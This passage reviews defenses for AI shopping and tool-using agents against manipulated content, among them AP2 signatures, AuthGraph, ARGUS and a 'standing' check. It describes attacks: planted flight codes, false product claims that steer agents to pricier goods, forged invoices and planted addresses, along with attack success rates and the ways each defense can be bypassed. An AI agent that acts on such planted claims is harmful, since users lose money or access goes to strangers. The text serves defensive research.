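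A valid signature doesn't show that the signed statement is true. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested this on AP2, a payment protocol for shopping agents that uses signed records of the user's intent, the cart and the payment. They added a false claim about stock or a product's lineage to a listing, and an agent running a Gemini Flash-Lite model chose a more expensive product in 73.3% of tests. Every signature was valid because the merchant had offered that product and nobody had altered the cart.

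Their defense blocks two other attacks because those attacks leave a mismatch in the records. The false fact leaves none, so the defense can only show the user any spending that the original request did not authorise and have them confirm it. A stated budget reduces these confirmations, but a lie can still steer the agent to a worse product within the budget.

A signature may even make a lie more convincing. In *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), the same three researchers had an agent choose between two software packages. One package's description contained a false claim about the other. The attack succeeded in all 72 cases without a signature and in 69 with a valid one. In half of the replies to signed packages, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature proved only who had published the package.

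### Which source may set which value

Other defenses check whether a value came from a source authorized to supply it. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes one called AuthGraph. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. An attacker has planted a flight code in a hotel listing.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the expected tool calls and the permitted source of each important value. The flight code must come from the flight search.
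2. The agent reads the search results, including the planted text, and proposes a booking with the attacker's code.
3. The software looks for that code in the results of the flight search. The code isn't there, so the software blocks the booking.

CaMeL and AuthGraph both plan before reading outside text, but AuthGraph lets the agent see that text and can extend the plan when the task depends on the text's contents. AuthGraph's checks roughly double the running time and quadruple the number of tokens.

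The plan is harder to write when the user leaves more open. A request to pay the latest electricity bill does not specify an amount or an account, so the agent has to get both from the bill. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for such tasks. ARGUS records which text led to which action and labels each passage as benign or anomalous, depending on whether it fits the task and has support in what the agent has already read. Before a payment goes out, ARGUS traces the amount and account back to the passages that support them. If any of these passages is anomalous, the benign ones alone must justify the payment. The payment must also stay within limits taken from the user's request at the start. If a note on the bill demanded a service charge to another account, that payment would fail the check because nothing else supports it.

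The table gives percentages from each team's own tests, on GPT-4o for AuthGraph and GPT-4o mini for ARGUS.

| Defense | Benchmark | Attack success, without and with defense | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthGraph | AgentDojo | 40 → 1 | 79 → 76 |
| AuthGraph | AgentDyn (open-ended tasks) | 39 → 2 | 53 → 51 |
| ARGUS | AgentDojo | 38.1 → 5.0 | 65.0 → 69.0 |
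| ARGUS | AgentLure (details left to context) | 28.8 → 3.8 | 92.5 → 87.5 |

These defenses reduce usefulness far less than CaMeL does. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CaMeL completed 53% of the AgentDojo tasks and none of the AgentDyn tasks. But both defenses still depend on models to judge text. When Weng and colleagues removed the step that labels passages, attack success on AgentLure rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the rate with no defense. Attackers who knew exactly how ARGUS worked raised attack success to only 5.9% overall, but to 15.0% for attacks hidden in messages between agents, where claims about earlier instructions are normal.

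ARGUS did less well in the Amazon study, where attackers trying to change outcomes such as refund amounts still succeeded 9.8% of the time. A false amount in a buyer's evidence can look like ordinary data, so the labelling step may accept it. AuthGraph has a similar weakness. One of its published checking prompts tells a model to accept a value unless the model can quote an injected instruction demanding that value, so a false statement that contains no instruction gets through.

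*Beyond Instruction Override* recommends accepting each important value only from a source authorised to set it. This would stop the inflated refund without anyone judging the buyer's honesty, provided the system knows which source is authorised. AuthGraph has to infer the permitted source from the user's request, and a mistake in that inference carries into every later check.

### When an entitled source lies

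Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AuthGraph would accept a fraudulent flight code if an attacker had tampered with the flight search itself. They also excluded from their evaluation cases where a user tells the agent to act on text that an attacker has changed. In one such case, the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a software project using her address from a file, but the attacker has planted a different address there. The honest and attacked runs use the same tools and take the address from the same permitted source, so AuthGraph cannot distinguish them.

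They argue that the agent has not exceeded its authority, because the user chose to trust the file. That definition is defensible, but a stranger still gets access to the project. The two runs are also indistinguishable only to a check that ignores the address. Comparing the address with the user's contacts might tell the runs apart.

ARGUS has the same limit. If a forged invoice is the only evidence of what the user owes, its account number and amount agree with everything the agent has read, and ARGUS allows the payment. Weng and colleagues recommend signed records, checks on who issued a document and comparisons between records. Each would give the agent evidence that differs between a genuine invoice and a forged one.

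The package study narrows the problem by asking who may make a claim about whom. Louck and colleagues call this right "standing". A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to announce that a competitor has abandoned theirs. More generally, a claim is admissible if

speaker = subject, or the platform has authorised the speaker to make that kind of claim

The check uses a model to identify whom a sentence is about, but the model never has to decide whether the sentence is true. The check flagged only 0.9% of 645 ordinary pairs of listings. When the software removed the flagged sentences and had the agent choose again, 130 of 131 previously successful attacks failed and none of 348 honest choices changed. On 13 other models, removing the sentences lowered the attack success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%.

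This check suits a catalogue in which each seller describes its own goods. It would be harder to use for travel reviews, in which people describe businesses they don't own. A platform could accept customers' reports about their own trips, but it would then accept reports from fake customers too. The check also, by design, doesn't stop a publisher from lying about its own package.

The valve buyer's rule has the same gap. Under it, the assistant accepts certificates only from the supplier register, which excludes the forum post about Aldmoor. But if Corvane's certificate had lapsed and the company sent the register a forged one, the assistant would find an entry there that looked valid. The factory could confirm each certificate with the issuing body, but that takes staff time, so it makes sense for a large order of safety valves and perhaps not for a box of washers.
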